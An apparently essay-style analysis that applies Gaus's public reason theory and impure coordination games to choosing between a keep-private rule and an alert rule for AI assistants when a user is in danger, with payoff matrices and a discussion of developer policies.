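# Choosing among acceptable rules for AI behavior as an impure coordination game

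## Why more than one rule for AI can be acceptable

In an impure coordination game, or battle of the sexes, everyone prefers matching choices to a mismatch, but people disagree about which match is best. The political philosopher Gerald Gaus used the game in *Précis* (2013), a short account of his book *The Order of Public Reason*, to explain how people who disagree about the ideal moral order can still come to share a moral rule. He was writing about "social morality", the everyday rules people rely on when they make demands of one another. Developers of AI systems face a choice with some of the same features. They have to decide how their systems treat people with very different values, and on some questions everyone may be able to accept several rules without agreeing on which is best. Gaus did not extend the game to AI himself, and doing so needs some care.

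### AI behavior rules and a running example

An AI behavior rule is a general instruction about what an AI system does in a kind of situation. Developers now publish long documents that contain such rules. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) calls the Model Spec a "public description of how we want our models to behave". Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) includes a rule that, where human life is at risk, Claude should by default "refer users to relevant emergency services or provide basic safety information". A business that builds a product on Claude cannot switch this off.

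Much of the constitution is less strict. Askell and Carlsmith, who wrote most of it, generally prefer training good judgment to imposing rules, partly because a rigid rule can teach the wrong lesson. A model that always had to recommend professional help on emotional topics, even when this didn't help the user, might learn to put caution ahead of users' needs in general. Askell and Carlsmith grant that clear rules are more predictable and make violations easier to spot, and they think rules make most sense where errors would do serious harm. A risk to someone's life is plausibly such a case.

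The emergency clause covers what Claude tells the user. It leaves open whether anyone else should learn of the danger, and reasonable people disagree about that. When an AI assistant learns that a user may be in serious danger, it could follow the keep-private rule (R1), telling no one and urging the user to seek help, or the alert rule (R2), under which someone outside the conversation is notified. OpenAI has had policies resembling both. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), it said that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for privacy. With *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), it began to offer adults the option of having a person they choose notified.

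Suppose the public has two groups. The privacy group thinks that people speak openly about danger only when they can trust that what they say won't be passed on. The protection group thinks that a person in real danger is often the one least able to seek help. To use invented numbers, suppose the privacy group's payoff is 10 and the protection group's is 4 if everyone lives under R1. If everyone lives under R2, the payoffs are 6 and 7. Both groups get 0 if there is no rule that everyone can rely on.

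The payoff without a rule is zero because the assistant still responds when a user mentions danger, but unpredictably. It may keep the matter private one day and raise an alarm the next. Since the privacy group then cannot count on confidentiality and the protection group cannot count on help, each would prefer the other group's favorite rule to no rule.

A payoff here shows where a group ranks an outcome after its members consider everything they care about, not just their own interests. Members of the protection group may prefer R2 (a payoff of 7 rather than 4) because of a conviction about what strangers deserve, even if they are never in danger and gain nothing personally from the rule. The privacy group's 10 and the protection group's 7 both mark a first choice, so the difference between them does not show which group cares more.

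### What public justification asks for

Gaus began with a worry about the authority behind moral rules. People use these rules to tell others what to do, and they do not simply accept a refusal. Gaus argued that if this authority is only a matter of some people obeying others, then morality is authoritarian, however well-meaning the people who invoke it. He took from Rousseau and Kant the idea that a person can be subject to a rule and still be free if their own reason endorses it.

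A rule is publicly justified only if each member of a suitably idealized public has sufficient reason, by their own standards, to accept it. Gaus applied this principle to laws as well as moral rules, and Ganghof (2012) points out in *Does public reason require supermajoritarian democracy?* that his version is demanding. It applies to each individual law, while other liberal theories apply it only to constitutional basics. It also lets people appeal to controversial reasons, including religious ones, so a reason most of the public rejects can still defeat a proposal.

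Members of the public can also accept the same rule for different reasons. One person might accept R1 because they believe in something like medical confidentiality, and another because they distrust technology companies. The test requires that each person has a reason that is good enough by their own standards.

Gaus used the term "evaluative standards" for the values and beliefs by which a person ranks rules. Two people may agree exactly on how bad it is to betray a confidence and how bad it is to leave someone in danger, yet rank R1 and R2 differently because only one of them expects an alert rule to frighten the most vulnerable users into silence. Better evidence might lead them to agree. It would help less if they agreed on every fact but differed over how much keeping a confidence matters. Gaus expected much of this second kind of disagreement to remain even after competent people had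 thought carefully, which is what philosophers mean by reasonable pluralism.

Such people can agree on many vague principles. Nearly everyone would accept that an assistant should do right by a user in danger, but that principle does not settle whether the assistant should send a message to the user's sister. Ganghof describes this as the typical situation in Gaus's theory, where members of the public can conclusively justify an abstract principle but then find several competing interpretations of it, none victorious and none defeated. R1 and R2 are two such interpretations.

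### Two eliminations

The test still excludes some rules. Gaus pictured the public comparing rules in pairs to decide which of the two to endorse, and also asking whether there is enough reason to grant each rule any authority at all. The example can be extended with two more candidates. Under a police rule, the assistant reports every mention of distress to the police. A delayed alert works like R2, except that the message goes out a week later. Suppose the two groups rank the options as follows, with 1 as the best.

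| Option | Privacy group | Protection group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-private rule (R1) | 1 | 4 | Remains |
| Alert rule (R2) | 2 | 1 | Remains |
| Delayed alert | 3 | 3 | Falls at the second elimination |
| No rule | 4 | 5 | Point of comparison |
| Police rule | 5 | 2 | Falls at the first elimination |

The first elimination removes any rule that someone ranks below having no rule on the matter. This removes the police rule, because the privacy group would rather have an unpredictable assistant than one that calls the police whenever a user is going through a hard time. Its members therefore have no reason of their own to accept the rule's authority, and the rule would fail even if the protection group ranked it first. The rules that every member of the public ranks above no rule form the eligible set, which here contains R1, R2 and the delayed alert.

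The second elimination removes any rule that everyone ranks below some other eligible rule, a test economists call the Pareto principle. It removes the delayed alert because both groups prefer R2. The protection group prefers R2 because a delayed alert comes too late to do much good. The privacy group prefers it because the same information leaves the conversation either way, so the delay protects no one's privacy. The protection group ranks the delayed alert above R1, but one eligible rule that everyone prefers is enough to eliminate it. R1 and R2 remain and make up the optimal eligible set.

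Let x ≻ᵢ y mean that person i ranks x above y, and let 0 stand for having no rule. The eligible set E contains every rule x that everyone ranks above having no rule (x ≻ᵢ 0 for all i). The optimal eligible set is what remains of E after removing every rule x that everyone ranks below the same rule y in E (y ≻ᵢ x for all i).

Gaus's summary of the book puts the two steps in a single sentence. Ganghof separates them but reverses the order, taking the Pareto step first. The order makes no difference as long as each person's ranking is consistent. Suppose the Pareto step removes rule B because everyone ranks it below rule A, and A then turns out to be ineligible because somebody ranks it below having no rule at all. That person must rank B lower still, so B was ineligible too, and the Pareto step has not removed an eligible rule.

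By definition, the optimal eligible set excludes any rule that everyone ranks below another eligible rule. So, leaving ties aside, for any two rules in the set, at least one person prefers the first and at least one prefers the second. Whenever the set contains more than one rule, people will therefore disagree about which is best, and someone will have to live under one rule while preferring another in the set.

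### Why the reasoning stops there

Gaus thought that reasoning on behalf of everyone could not include a third step that picks between R1 and R2. The only basis for such a choice is the members' own rankings, which conflict on this pair. Any argument that R1 is better relies on standards that put privacy first, which the protection group has no reason to adopt, and arguments for R2 face the same objection from the privacy group. Gaus wrote that, from the impartial point of view, "no rule in the optimal eligible set is better than any ...".

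People could vote on which rule to adopt, but they can also disagree about the voting procedure, including how large a majority is needed and who can vote. In *Justificatory Liberalism* (1996), Gaus argued that the public could conclusively justify a form of constitutional democracy to act as umpire among the surviving proposals, and he favored requiring more than a simple majority. Ganghof replies that Gaus's own principles do not support this preference once everyone agrees on the optimal eligible set, since every proposal in it is already better than having no law and none deserves an advantage over the others. In his later book, Gaus instead argued that a population can converge on one of the surviving rules without first justifying any method of selection, a process he modeled as an impure coordination game.

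John Rawls tried to derive a single answer. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he imagined parties who choose principles for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance". They know general facts about human life, but not their own social position, talents or conception of a good life. Since they all have the same information and reason in the same way, they all find the same arguments persuasive, and the group's choice is the one any single party would make.

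In the example, the veil would hide from each party whether they belong to the privacy group or the protection group. This removes the disagreement, but the parties still need a method for deciding. A party who assumed an even chance of being in either group and compared average payoffs would pick R1, which averages 7 against 6.5 for R2. A party who guarded against the worst result, as Rawls's parties do, would pick R2, whose lowest payoff is 6, compared with 4 for R1. Both methods also compare one group's payoffs with the other's, which isn't valid when payoffs only record rankings. Rawls avoided this problem by having his parties compare shares of basic goods such as liberties and income. But it is hard to see how a list of such goods could settle a conflict between confidentiality and rescue without taking a side.

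Gaus's complaint was more general. He credited Rawls with pointing the way, but argued that the solution fails under pluralism, because people with very different values are unlikely to have good reasons to endorse the same rules. The veil produces a single answer by removing the standards that real people use. Once it is lifted, a member of the protection group can fairly ask why they should be bound by the choice of someone who lacked their convictions. Rawls later gave some ground in *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997), allowing that reasonable citizens might hold any of a family of liberal conceptions of justice, of which his own was only one.

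### Who belongs to the public

The main objection is that the result depends on who counts as a member of the public and on how far the theory idealizes them. Every member holds a veto at the first elimination, so adding a group can change which rules survive. If a third group believes that a machine must never pass on a confidence, and would prefer no rule to R2, then R2 is eliminated and R1 wins outright. If the added group instead regards silence in the face of danger as worse than having no rule, R1 is eliminated. If both groups are present, no rule survives.

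Idealization has a similar effect. Someone might rank R2 below no rule only because they falsely believe that alerts go to employers. If the theory takes people as they are, that person can veto R2 because of the mistake. But if it corrects many of people's beliefs and values, the two groups start to differ less, and the outcome moves back towards that of Rawls's single chooser.

Lister (2011) makes a related argument against attempts to use public justification to forbid some state policies while permitting others. He argues that this requires quite specific assumptions about which moral preferences count as reasonable and how to measure coercion. On his argument, reasonable people will disagree about those assumptions too, and therefore about which laws are in the eligible set, even though public justification was meant to cope with disagreement.

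The *Précis* describes the public in a way that suggests a reply, though it answers no critic by name. Gaus made his "Members of the Public" only "moderately idealized versions of actual participants in social morality", people who appreciate the reasons that their real counterparts already have. On his account, having a reason means that one would affirm it after adequate deliberation, which falls well short of perfect deliberation. The idealized version of the person with the false belief about employers has the facts right, because ordinary reflection and a look at the policy would correct the mistake. The idealized member of the privacy group keeps the same values, because reasons based on new values would belong to somebody else, and the real person would merely obey a rule that rested on them.

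This handles the two extremes fairly well and leaves the middle vague. "Moderately" is a matter of degree, so two theorists could apply the word in good faith and get different eligible sets. Gaus could rely on the ancient and familiar practice of social morality, which gives a rough idea of who takes part and how much reflection people may expect of each other. Rules for AI behavior have no comparable practice behind them yet. Their public might be the users of one product, or it might include the sister who receives the alert and the people whom users talk about without their knowledge. A developer free to decide who counts as the public could get nearly any rule to pass. In the example, R1 and R2 both remain eligible by stipulation. For a real pair of rules, it would be a factual claim that the people concerned, given accurate information and some time to think, would prefer either rule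 to not knowing what the assistant will do.

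## The impure coordination game and its equilibria

If the two groups come to share R1 or R2, the cause must be something other than reasoning on everyone's behalf. Gaus's explanation uses game theory, the study of situations in which a person's best choice depends on what others do.

A game has players, a set of options for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of choices. With two players, a matrix can show these. One player picks a row and the other a column, and each cell lists both payoffs, the row player's first. Neither knows the other's choice when making their own. This can be true even if they act months apart, as firms planning rival marketing campaigns do in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*.

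### Alf and Betty

In Gaus's game, Alf and Betty each act on one of two moral rules, x or y. Alf's evaluative standards favor x, and Betty's favor y. A player gets 3 if both act on the rule that player prefers, 2 if both act on the other rule, and 1 if they act on different rules.

| | Betty acts on x | Betty acts on y |
|---|---|---|
| **Alf acts on x** | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **Alf acts on y** | 1, 1 | 2, 3 |

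Suppose both act on x. Betty would rather they both acted on y, but switching alone would take her from 2 to 1. If both act on y, Alf is in the same position. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no one gains by changing only their own choice. It is strict if anyone who changes alone does worse, so both matches are strict equilibria. A mismatch is not an equilibrium, because if Alf acts on x and Betty on y, either could go from 1 to 2 by adopting the other's rule. If both switched at once, they would still be mismatched.

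The name "battle of the sexes" comes from a story that R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa told in 1957. A man and a woman want to spend the evening together, but he prefers a prize fight and she prefers the ballet. Gaus applied the same structure to moral rules. Before Alf and Betty share a rule, he can't show her that she has reason to accept rule x over rule y, because y is better by her standards. But once Alf acts on x, Betty is choosing between sharing x with him and acting on y alone, and her own standards favor sharing x. She doesn't need to adopt Alf's values or even understand them. In Gaus's words, she has reason to comply "consulting only her own evaluative standards", so Alf can hold her to the rule without merely imposing his will.

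Gaus also thought that an actual equilibrium has moral properties that a merely possible one lacks. People can form expectations around an actual rule and make demands based on it. If the population settles on x, x becomes the only publicly justified rule on the matter, though y would have had that status if people had settled on it instead.

A skeptic could reply that Betty has her reason only because Alf won't give way, and that Gaus is really describing capitulation. The eligibility test answers part of this. Betty prefers x to having no rule, whereas the privacy group would rather have no rule than the police rule. If everyone else acted on the police rule, the privacy group would gain by refusing to follow it, so the rule could not last in this game unless somebody punished refusal, which would change the payoffs. In general, if a mismatch is exactly as bad as having no rule, the common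 rules that form strict equilibria are the eligible ones. The test therefore protects Betty from a rule she finds worse than none, but it gives her no reason to think that the shared rule should have been Alf's favorite.

Being an equilibrium doesn't make a rule a good choice. The delayed alert is eligible, so it too would be a strict equilibrium, even though both groups would rather have R2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on game theory illustrates this with the game Hi-lo, in which both players get 10 if they match on one option and 1 if they match on the other. Both matches are Nash equilibria. This is why Gaus needs the second elimination, and his conclusion covers only equilibria within the optimal eligible set.

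### Solving the running example

The same method works for R1 and R2 if each group counts as a single player. A group that acts on R1 treats it as the common rule. Its members rely on R1 when they talk to the assistant and object when the assistant departs from it.

| | Protection group acts on R1 | Protection group acts on R2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Privacy group acts on R1** | 10, 4 | 0, 0 |
| **Privacy group acts on R2** | 0, 0 | 6, 7 |

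R1 and R2 are both strict equilibria. If both groups act on R1, switching alone would reduce the protection group's payoff from 4 to 0 and the privacy group's from 10 to 0. If both act on R2, a group that switched alone would lose its payoff of 6 or 7. Nothing in the matrix favors one equilibrium over the other, provided that neither group can move first and let the other see its choice.

The game also has a mixed equilibrium, in which each group randomizes between R1 and R2. A group will do this only if both options give it the same expected payoff (the average weighted by probability). Let q be the probability that the protection group acts on R1. The privacy group then expects 10q from R1 and 6(1 − q) from R2, which are equal when q = 3/8. Let p be the probability that the privacy group acts on R1. The protection group then expects 4p from R1 and 7(1 − p) from R2, which are equal when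 p = 7/11.

With these probabilities, both groups act on R1 in 21 cases out of 88 (7/11 × 3/8) and on R2 in 20 out of 88 (4/11 × 5/8), so they match about 47% of the time. The expected payoff is 3.75 for the privacy group and about 2.55 for the protection group. Each group would do better if both acted on the rule it likes less (6 for the privacy group, 4 for the protection group).

Impure coordination games typically have a mixed equilibrium that is worse for both players than coordinating on either option. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), two people want to have dinner together but prefer different restaurants. Each gets 2 from meeting at their own favorite, 1 from meeting at the other's, and 0 from not meeting. In the mixed equilibrium, each expects only 2/3, because they go to different restaurants more often than not. This equilibrium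 treats them equally, but each would be better off if they always met at the other's favorite.

The mixed equilibrium is hard to believe as a prediction of what people will do. Each group's probability depends on the other group's payoffs. If the privacy group valued a shared R1 at 20 instead of 10, it would still act on R1 with probability 7/11, while the protection group's probability of acting on R1 would fall from 3/8 to 3/13.

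The two fractions are more useful as thresholds. The privacy group does better with R1 if it thinks the protection group is more than 3/8 likely to act on R1. For the protection group to do better with R1, it must think the privacy group is more than 7/11 likely to act on it. Suppose each group has no idea what the other will do and treats both options as equally likely. The privacy group expects 5 from R1 and 3 from R2, so it acts on R1. The protection group expects 2 from R1 and 3.5 from R2, so it acts on R2. Both groups then get 0, even though each reasoned sensibly.

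### Five other games

Fairly small changes in how people rank the outcomes can produce a different game with different remedies. *Names for Games* (Bruns, 2015) describes a map of two-player games in which swapping payoffs turns one game into a neighboring one. Several of these neighbors could plausibly describe a dispute about an AI rule. In each matrix, the privacy group picks the row and its payoff comes first.

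In **pure coordination**, the players need to match but don't mind which option they match on. Suppose both groups have accepted R2 and still have to choose which of two standard phrases should begin an alert, so that the recipient knows it is genuine.

| | Phrase A | Phrase B |
|---|---|---|
| **Phrase A** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Phrase B** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Everyone needs to use the same phrase, but nobody cares which one. A credible announcement would settle the choice, and no one would have grounds to resent it. The choice between R1 and R2 would become a pure coordination game like this one only if both groups stopped caring which rule they shared.

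A **stag hunt** has two equilibria, and both players prefer the same one. Suppose alerts go to a telephone line that works only if both groups supply volunteers. Either group can instead run a small helpline of its own, which does a modest amount of good whatever the other group does.

| | Supply volunteers | Run own helpline |
|---|---|---|
| **Supply volunteers** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Run own helpline** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

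The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives these payoffs for two hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. The groups no longer disagree about what is best, but each has to trust the other. If a group thinks there is a 50% chance that the other will supply volunteers, its expected payoff is 2 from joining the shared line and 3 from running its own helpline. Both groups may therefore run their own helplines, even though both would prefer the shared line.

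The telephone line example becomes a **prisoner's dilemma** if volunteers from either group can keep the line running for everyone, but a group loses more by supplying volunteers than its own members gain from them.

| | Supply volunteers | Supply none |
|---|---|---|
| **Supply volunteers** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Supply none** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Each group now does better by supplying no volunteers, whatever the other does. The only equilibrium of this prisoner's dilemma gives both groups 2 when they could have had 3. Talking beforehand wouldn't help without enforcement, because each group would gain by breaking an agreement to supply volunteers. But neither group wants to break an agreement on R1 or R2 as long as it expects the other to keep it, so the main difficulty there is reaching an agreement.

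The players in a prisoner's dilemma need not be selfish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on game theory describes two saints who face one over which city to nominate for aid, because one wants only to feed hungry children in Calcutta and the other only those in Bogotá. Earlier in his book, Gaus argued that people can't reason their way out of the temptation to cheat by thinking only about how to advance their own ends, and that social life therefore needs moral rules. By the time Alf and Betty face each other, both are willing to act on a moral rule, and the only open question is which one.

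In **chicken**, two drivers head towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. W. W. Norton's *A Primer on Game Theory* describes it as a prisoner's dilemma with each player's two worst outcomes swapped, so that the worst result comes when both stand firm. Suppose both groups are lobbying a developer. If one holds firm and the other gives way, the first gets its favorite rule. If both give way, the developer lets each user choose between the rules, and each group prefers this to having the other's favorite rule. If both hold firm, the developer stops the assistant from discussing danger at all, which both groups consider the worst result.

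| | Give way | Hold firm |
|---|---|---|
| **Give way** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **Hold firm** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

In each equilibrium where neither group randomizes, one group holds firm and the other gives way. The compromise is unstable because either group could do better by holding firm while the other still compromises. The group that seems more willing to risk both sides holding firm has the advantage, so a group can gain by exaggerating its willingness.

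The lobbying contest is chicken because mutual concession produces something that both groups like fairly well. The original choice between R1 and R2 resembles it in that each group could insist on its favorite or give way. But if both gave way, the privacy group would act on R2 and the protection group on R1, so they would mismatch, as they would if both insisted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on convention has a similar case, in which a phone call drops and each caller would rather the other paid to call back. If both wait, they don't talk, and if both call, each gets a busy signal.

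In **pure conflict**, the players have no shared interest. If each group would rather have no rule than the other group's favorite, and having no rule still has a payoff of 0, then each group's payoff from the other's favorite is now negative.

| | Act on R1 | Act on R2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Act on R1** | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |
| **Act on R2** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |

Whatever one group gains, the other loses. Each group does best to follow its favorite rule regardless of what the other does, so the only equilibrium is a mismatch. Neither rule is eligible, and the groups have nothing to coordinate on. This could happen if, for example, alerts under R2 started to reach employers while R1 left so many people without help that the protection group no longer tolerated it.

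If the privacy group came to rank R2 below no rule and the protection group's preferences stayed the same, the privacy group would act on R1 whatever the other group did. The protection group would then do better to act on R1 too, for a payoff of 4 rather than 0. Each group can therefore gain by saying that it finds the other's favorite rule intolerable, whether or not this is true, so their public statements are not enough to establish which game they are in.

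### Ordinal and cardinal payoffs

Most of this analysis treats payoffs as ordinal, meaning that it uses only the order of each player's payoffs. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on game theory, 3, 2 and 1 represent the same ranking as 7,326, 12.6 and −1,000,000. Replacing the privacy group's 10, 6 and 0 and the protection group's 7, 4 and 0 with 3, 2 and 1 gives Alf and Betty's matrix, so the running example and Gaus's game are the same game in ordinal terms.

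Ordinal payoffs are enough to find the eligible set, apply the Pareto principle and show that R1 and R2 are strict equilibria. They also support Gaus's claim that each person has a reason to follow the prevailing rule, since Betty only has to rank sharing x above acting on y alone.

Rankings alone can't determine the mixed equilibrium. With Gaus's numbers, Alf and Betty would each act on their own favorite with probability 2/3 and would match 44% of the time. With the numbers for R1 and R2, the probabilities are 7/11 for the privacy group and 5/8 for the protection group, and the groups match 47% of the time. Both sets of numbers give the same rankings, so the difference comes from the gaps between the numbers, which means the payoffs are cardinal.

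In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave these gaps a meaning in terms of choices between gambles. If the privacy group's 10, 6 and 0 are cardinal, the group is indifferent between R2 for certain and a gamble with a 60% chance of R1 and a 40% chance of no rule. Likewise, if the protection group's 7, 4 and 0 are cardinal, it is indifferent between R1 for certain and a gamble with a 4/7 chance of R2 and a 3/7 chance of no rule. All expected-payoff calculations need cardinal payoffs, including those for the thresholds of 3/8 and 7/11, the comparison of 2 with 3 in the stag hunt, and the value to each group of a lottery between R1 and R2.

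Calculating the probabilities in the mixed equilibrium requires more than people's rankings of the outcomes. A member of the protection group may be certain that R2 is better than R1 and still have no idea at what odds they would risk ending up with no rule. They may also think it wrong to gamble with other people's safety. The mixed equilibrium would then have no definite probabilities, though R1 and R2 would both remain strict equilibria.

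The zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary even for cardinal payoffs. Subtracting 1 from all of Alf and Betty's payoffs gives the restaurant game, with the same probabilities of 2/3. Multiplying all of the protection group's payoffs by 100 would not change the equilibria of the running example. Comparing the privacy group's loss under R2 (10 − 6 = 4) with the protection group's loss under R1 (7 − 4 = 3) therefore requires assuming that a unit of payoff means the same for both groups.

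## Whether the choice of AI rules has this form

In the matrix for R1 and R2, the two groups are the players, neither sees the other's choice, and both get nothing if they fail to match. These assumptions suit the everyday morality Gaus had in mind. But an AI assistant is a product. A company decides how it behaves and can change that behavior for all users at once or for individual users.

### Who the players are

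Alf and Betty follow moral rules themselves and hold each other to them. When the rule is for an AI, the assistant follows it, and neither group controls the assistant directly. People can still decide how much to tell the assistant, how to respond to an alert about a friend, which product to use and what to demand from its developer.

Suppose a developer has settled on R1 and complaints will not change this. The privacy group gets 10 whether or not the protection group accepts the rule. The protection group gets 4 if its members plan around R1, for instance by checking on their friends themselves, and 0 if they count on an alert that never comes. Each group adapts to the developer and can ignore the other. The groups are playing a coordination game only if their demands affect what the assistant does. If a developer under pressure from both sides keeps changing the rule or applies it unevenly,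 nobody can rely on it, which is the mismatch in the matrix. The citizens' version of the game therefore applies while the rule is undecided or public pressure could reopen it.

Developers' own payoffs depend on customers, reputation and legal risk. They gain in some respects by choosing the same rule, since a friend who receives an alert is more likely to take it seriously if every assistant sends the same kind. They can also gain by choosing different rules. Suppose 60 million people would use only an assistant that follows R1, 40 million would use only one that follows R2, and two developers that offer the same rule split its users equally. The payoffs are in millions of users, with developer A's first.

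| | Developer B offers R1 | Developer B offers R2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer A offers R1** | 30, 30 | 60, 40 |
| **Developer A offers R2** | 40, 60 | 20, 20 |

If both developers offer R1, either can raise its payoff from 30 to 40 by switching to R2, so the strict equilibria are the two outcomes in which the developers offer different rules. Each developer would prefer to serve the larger group. This is still a battle of the sexes, with one player's options relabeled, but the developers have to coordinate on being different, and the public ends up with two rules.

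That result depends on some users refusing an assistant whose rule they don't prefer. If all 100 million would use an assistant anyway, and would choose by its rule only when the developers differ, then developers with the same rule get 50 million users each. A developer then does better with R1 whatever its rival does (50 million rather than 40 million if the rival offers R1, and 60 million rather than 50 million if the rival offers R2). Both therefore offer R1, even though neither cares about having a common rule. OpenAI relies on a related market pressure. The October 2025 version of its *Model Spec* (2025) gives businesses that build on its models wide latitude, because OpenAI expects those with overly restrictive rules to lose out to competitors.

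A state can require one rule for every assistant within its borders. In the market with picky users, a state that required R2 would leave each developer with 20 million users, and 60 million people would have no assistant they were willing to use. But if one state requires R1 and its neighbor requires R2, each gets its favorite at home. The burden falls on developers that maintain two versions and on people whose conversations cross a border. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, the assistant already follows applicable local law, within limits, and must tell users what kind of information it has removed or added for legal reasons. States can still do well when their rules differ, so the zeros in the matrix describe their situation poorly.

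### Who moves first

A developer usually announces its rule before the public reacts. Suppose a developer that shares the privacy group's priorities commits to R1, and everyone believes the commitment. The protection group must choose between 4 and 0, so it accepts R1 and the payoffs are (10, 4). If a developer sympathetic to the protection group commits to R2 first, the privacy group must choose between 6 and 0, so it accepts R2 and the payoffs are (6, 7). The privacy group therefore gains 4 when its side moves first rather than second, and the protection group gains 3, each on its own scale.

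Each group still does better by moving second than in the mixed equilibrium, so each has some reason to welcome a commitment, even to the rule it likes less.

The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) how a bargainer can gain by giving up the freedom to back down. The other side then has to accept the bargainer's terms or go without an agreement. This works only if the other side knows about the commitment, believes it, and has not already made one of its own. Schelling's examples include negotiators with instructions they cannot change, and union leaders who raise their members' hopes before wage talks so that conceding would hurt the leaders themselves.

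Publishing a rule can have a similar effect. A developer that has promised confidentiality will anger users if it starts sending alerts. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that published rules "constrain change by requiring any change to be explicit". This constraint is fairly weak. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record four updates to the Model Spec between September 2025 and August 2026. OpenAI also explained why it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, then less than a year later offered alerts to a chosen contact. Those two policies are compatible, but a protection group that watched the change could reasonably decide to keep pressing for R2 instead of adapting to R1.

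Users' habits may commit a developer to a rule more strongly than a published document does. After a few years under R1, people will have told their assistants things they would never have said under R2, and switching to R2 would affect all of them. A developer could become committed in this way unintentionally, by shipping a default to hundreds of millions of users.

The advantage of moving first also gives both sides a reason to hurry, which can produce the mismatch they want to avoid. Suppose the privacy group expects R2 to become the common rule if it waits, which would give it a payoff of 6. If a sympathetic developer commits to R1 now, the group gets 10, unless another developer commits to R2 at the same time and neither gives way. In that case the group gets 0. Committing is therefore worth the risk if the chance of such a clash is below 40%. For the protection group, which gets 7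 under R2 and 4 under R1, the threshold is 3/7, or about 43%. If both sides put the risk at one third, both would commit.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic do now

The companies' policies don't divide neatly into R1 and R2, partly because a model and the company that runs it can follow different rules. Under the October 2025 Model Spec, the model must not act as an enforcer of law or morality, for example by whistleblowing. If a user is frightened because a stranger won't leave the area outside their home, the model should tell them to call emergency services. OpenAI labels a reply in which the model contacts the police itself as "overstepping". OpenAI mentions no change on this point in its summaries of the two later updates.

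OpenAI sometimes contacts the police about users' conversations. According to its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated systems flag conversations, trained reviewers read them in context, and a small number go to a deeper investigation with structured criteria. The company notifies law enforcement if the risk of harm to others is imminent and credible, and may do so even if the user never discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. OpenAI made over 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*), but it gave no baseline for comparison.

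When the danger is to the user, the policy depends on who the user is. Adults get something close to R1 by default, or a version of R2 if they turn on Trusted Contact. The contact has to accept an invitation within a week. If the system later detects a serious risk of self-harm, it warns the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Human reviewers then decide whether to send the contact a short message that gives the general reason for concern but doesn't include the chat. OpenAI aims to finish this review within an hour.

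Teenagers whose accounts are linked to a parent's get a different version of R2. OpenAI may notify the parent if reviewers see signs of acute distress, though the parent can't read the conversations. Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off* that the company extended these notices in July 2026 to cover teenagers who break its rules on violence.

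Anthropic also reports some users. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company told police about a chat in which a Florida woman allegedly threatened to "shoot up" a sheriff's office, and that deputies arrested her at home. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) covers this case and one from six weeks earlier, in which a man told Claude he had bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. The man later said he had been joking, and the woman told investigators that she used Claude as a diary.

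Brinsa complains that Anthropic's policies set out what the company may do without explaining who decides, how quickly, or how serious a threat has to be, but does not argue that Anthropic should have kept quiet in either case. These gaps affect the payoffs because users who don't know the threshold can't plan around it. Even if Anthropic's staff apply a consistent procedure, the situation for these users is much like having no rule. A member of the privacy group can't tell whether a dark joke will stay private, and a member of the protection group can't tell whether a real threat would reach the police.

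At both companies, people rather than the model decide whether to call the police. Human review catches errors that an automated alarm would not, which gives each company a good reason to require it whatever the other does. The companies may therefore have reached this position separately, so their similar rules are weak evidence that developers are playing a coordination game.

### What a common rule is worth

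The zeros in the matrix also depend on the assumption that people get nothing from a rule unless everyone shares it. Predictability is the most obvious benefit of a shared rule. OpenAI argues that a public standard helps people tell whether a behavior is "a bug or a feature". It also argues that published rules help people coordinate even when they disagree, which is close to Gaus's view. But a user mainly needs to know which rule applies to their own conversations. If their settings page shows R1, it matters little to them that a stranger's assistant follows R2.

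A shared rule would also make audits cheaper and their results easier to compare, because an auditor needs a published rule for each product and a way to test whether the product follows it. OpenAI has made a shared rule easier to adopt by placing the Model Spec in the public domain and releasing a set of tests based on it, so another developer could use the same text and the same tests.

Third parties have a stronger interest in everyone having the same rule. One example is a sister who would receive alerts. If every assistant follows R2, she can tell what an alert means and, to some extent, what the absence of one means. If half of all users have chosen R1, she can infer very little from silence unless she knows which rule her brother chose. She had no part in that choice, and he may not want her to know about it.

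AI agents that deal with one another raise the same difficulty. An assistant that follows R1 might pass part of a task to another company's agent, along with details about the user's state of mind. If that agent follows R2, the user loses the confidentiality they were promised. The Model Spec requires an assistant that delegates work to ensure that the other agents, and any agents they use in turn, stay within the limits the user agreed to. A developer can check this among its own systems, but doing so between companies would require either a common rule or a reliable way for agents to show which rule they follow.

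A good part of the value of a common rule therefore comes from people knowing what the rule is, which they can do even when several rules are in force. The rest comes from everyone having the same rule, and this mostly benefits people and systems that deal with many users and did not choose those users' settings.

### Different rules for different communities

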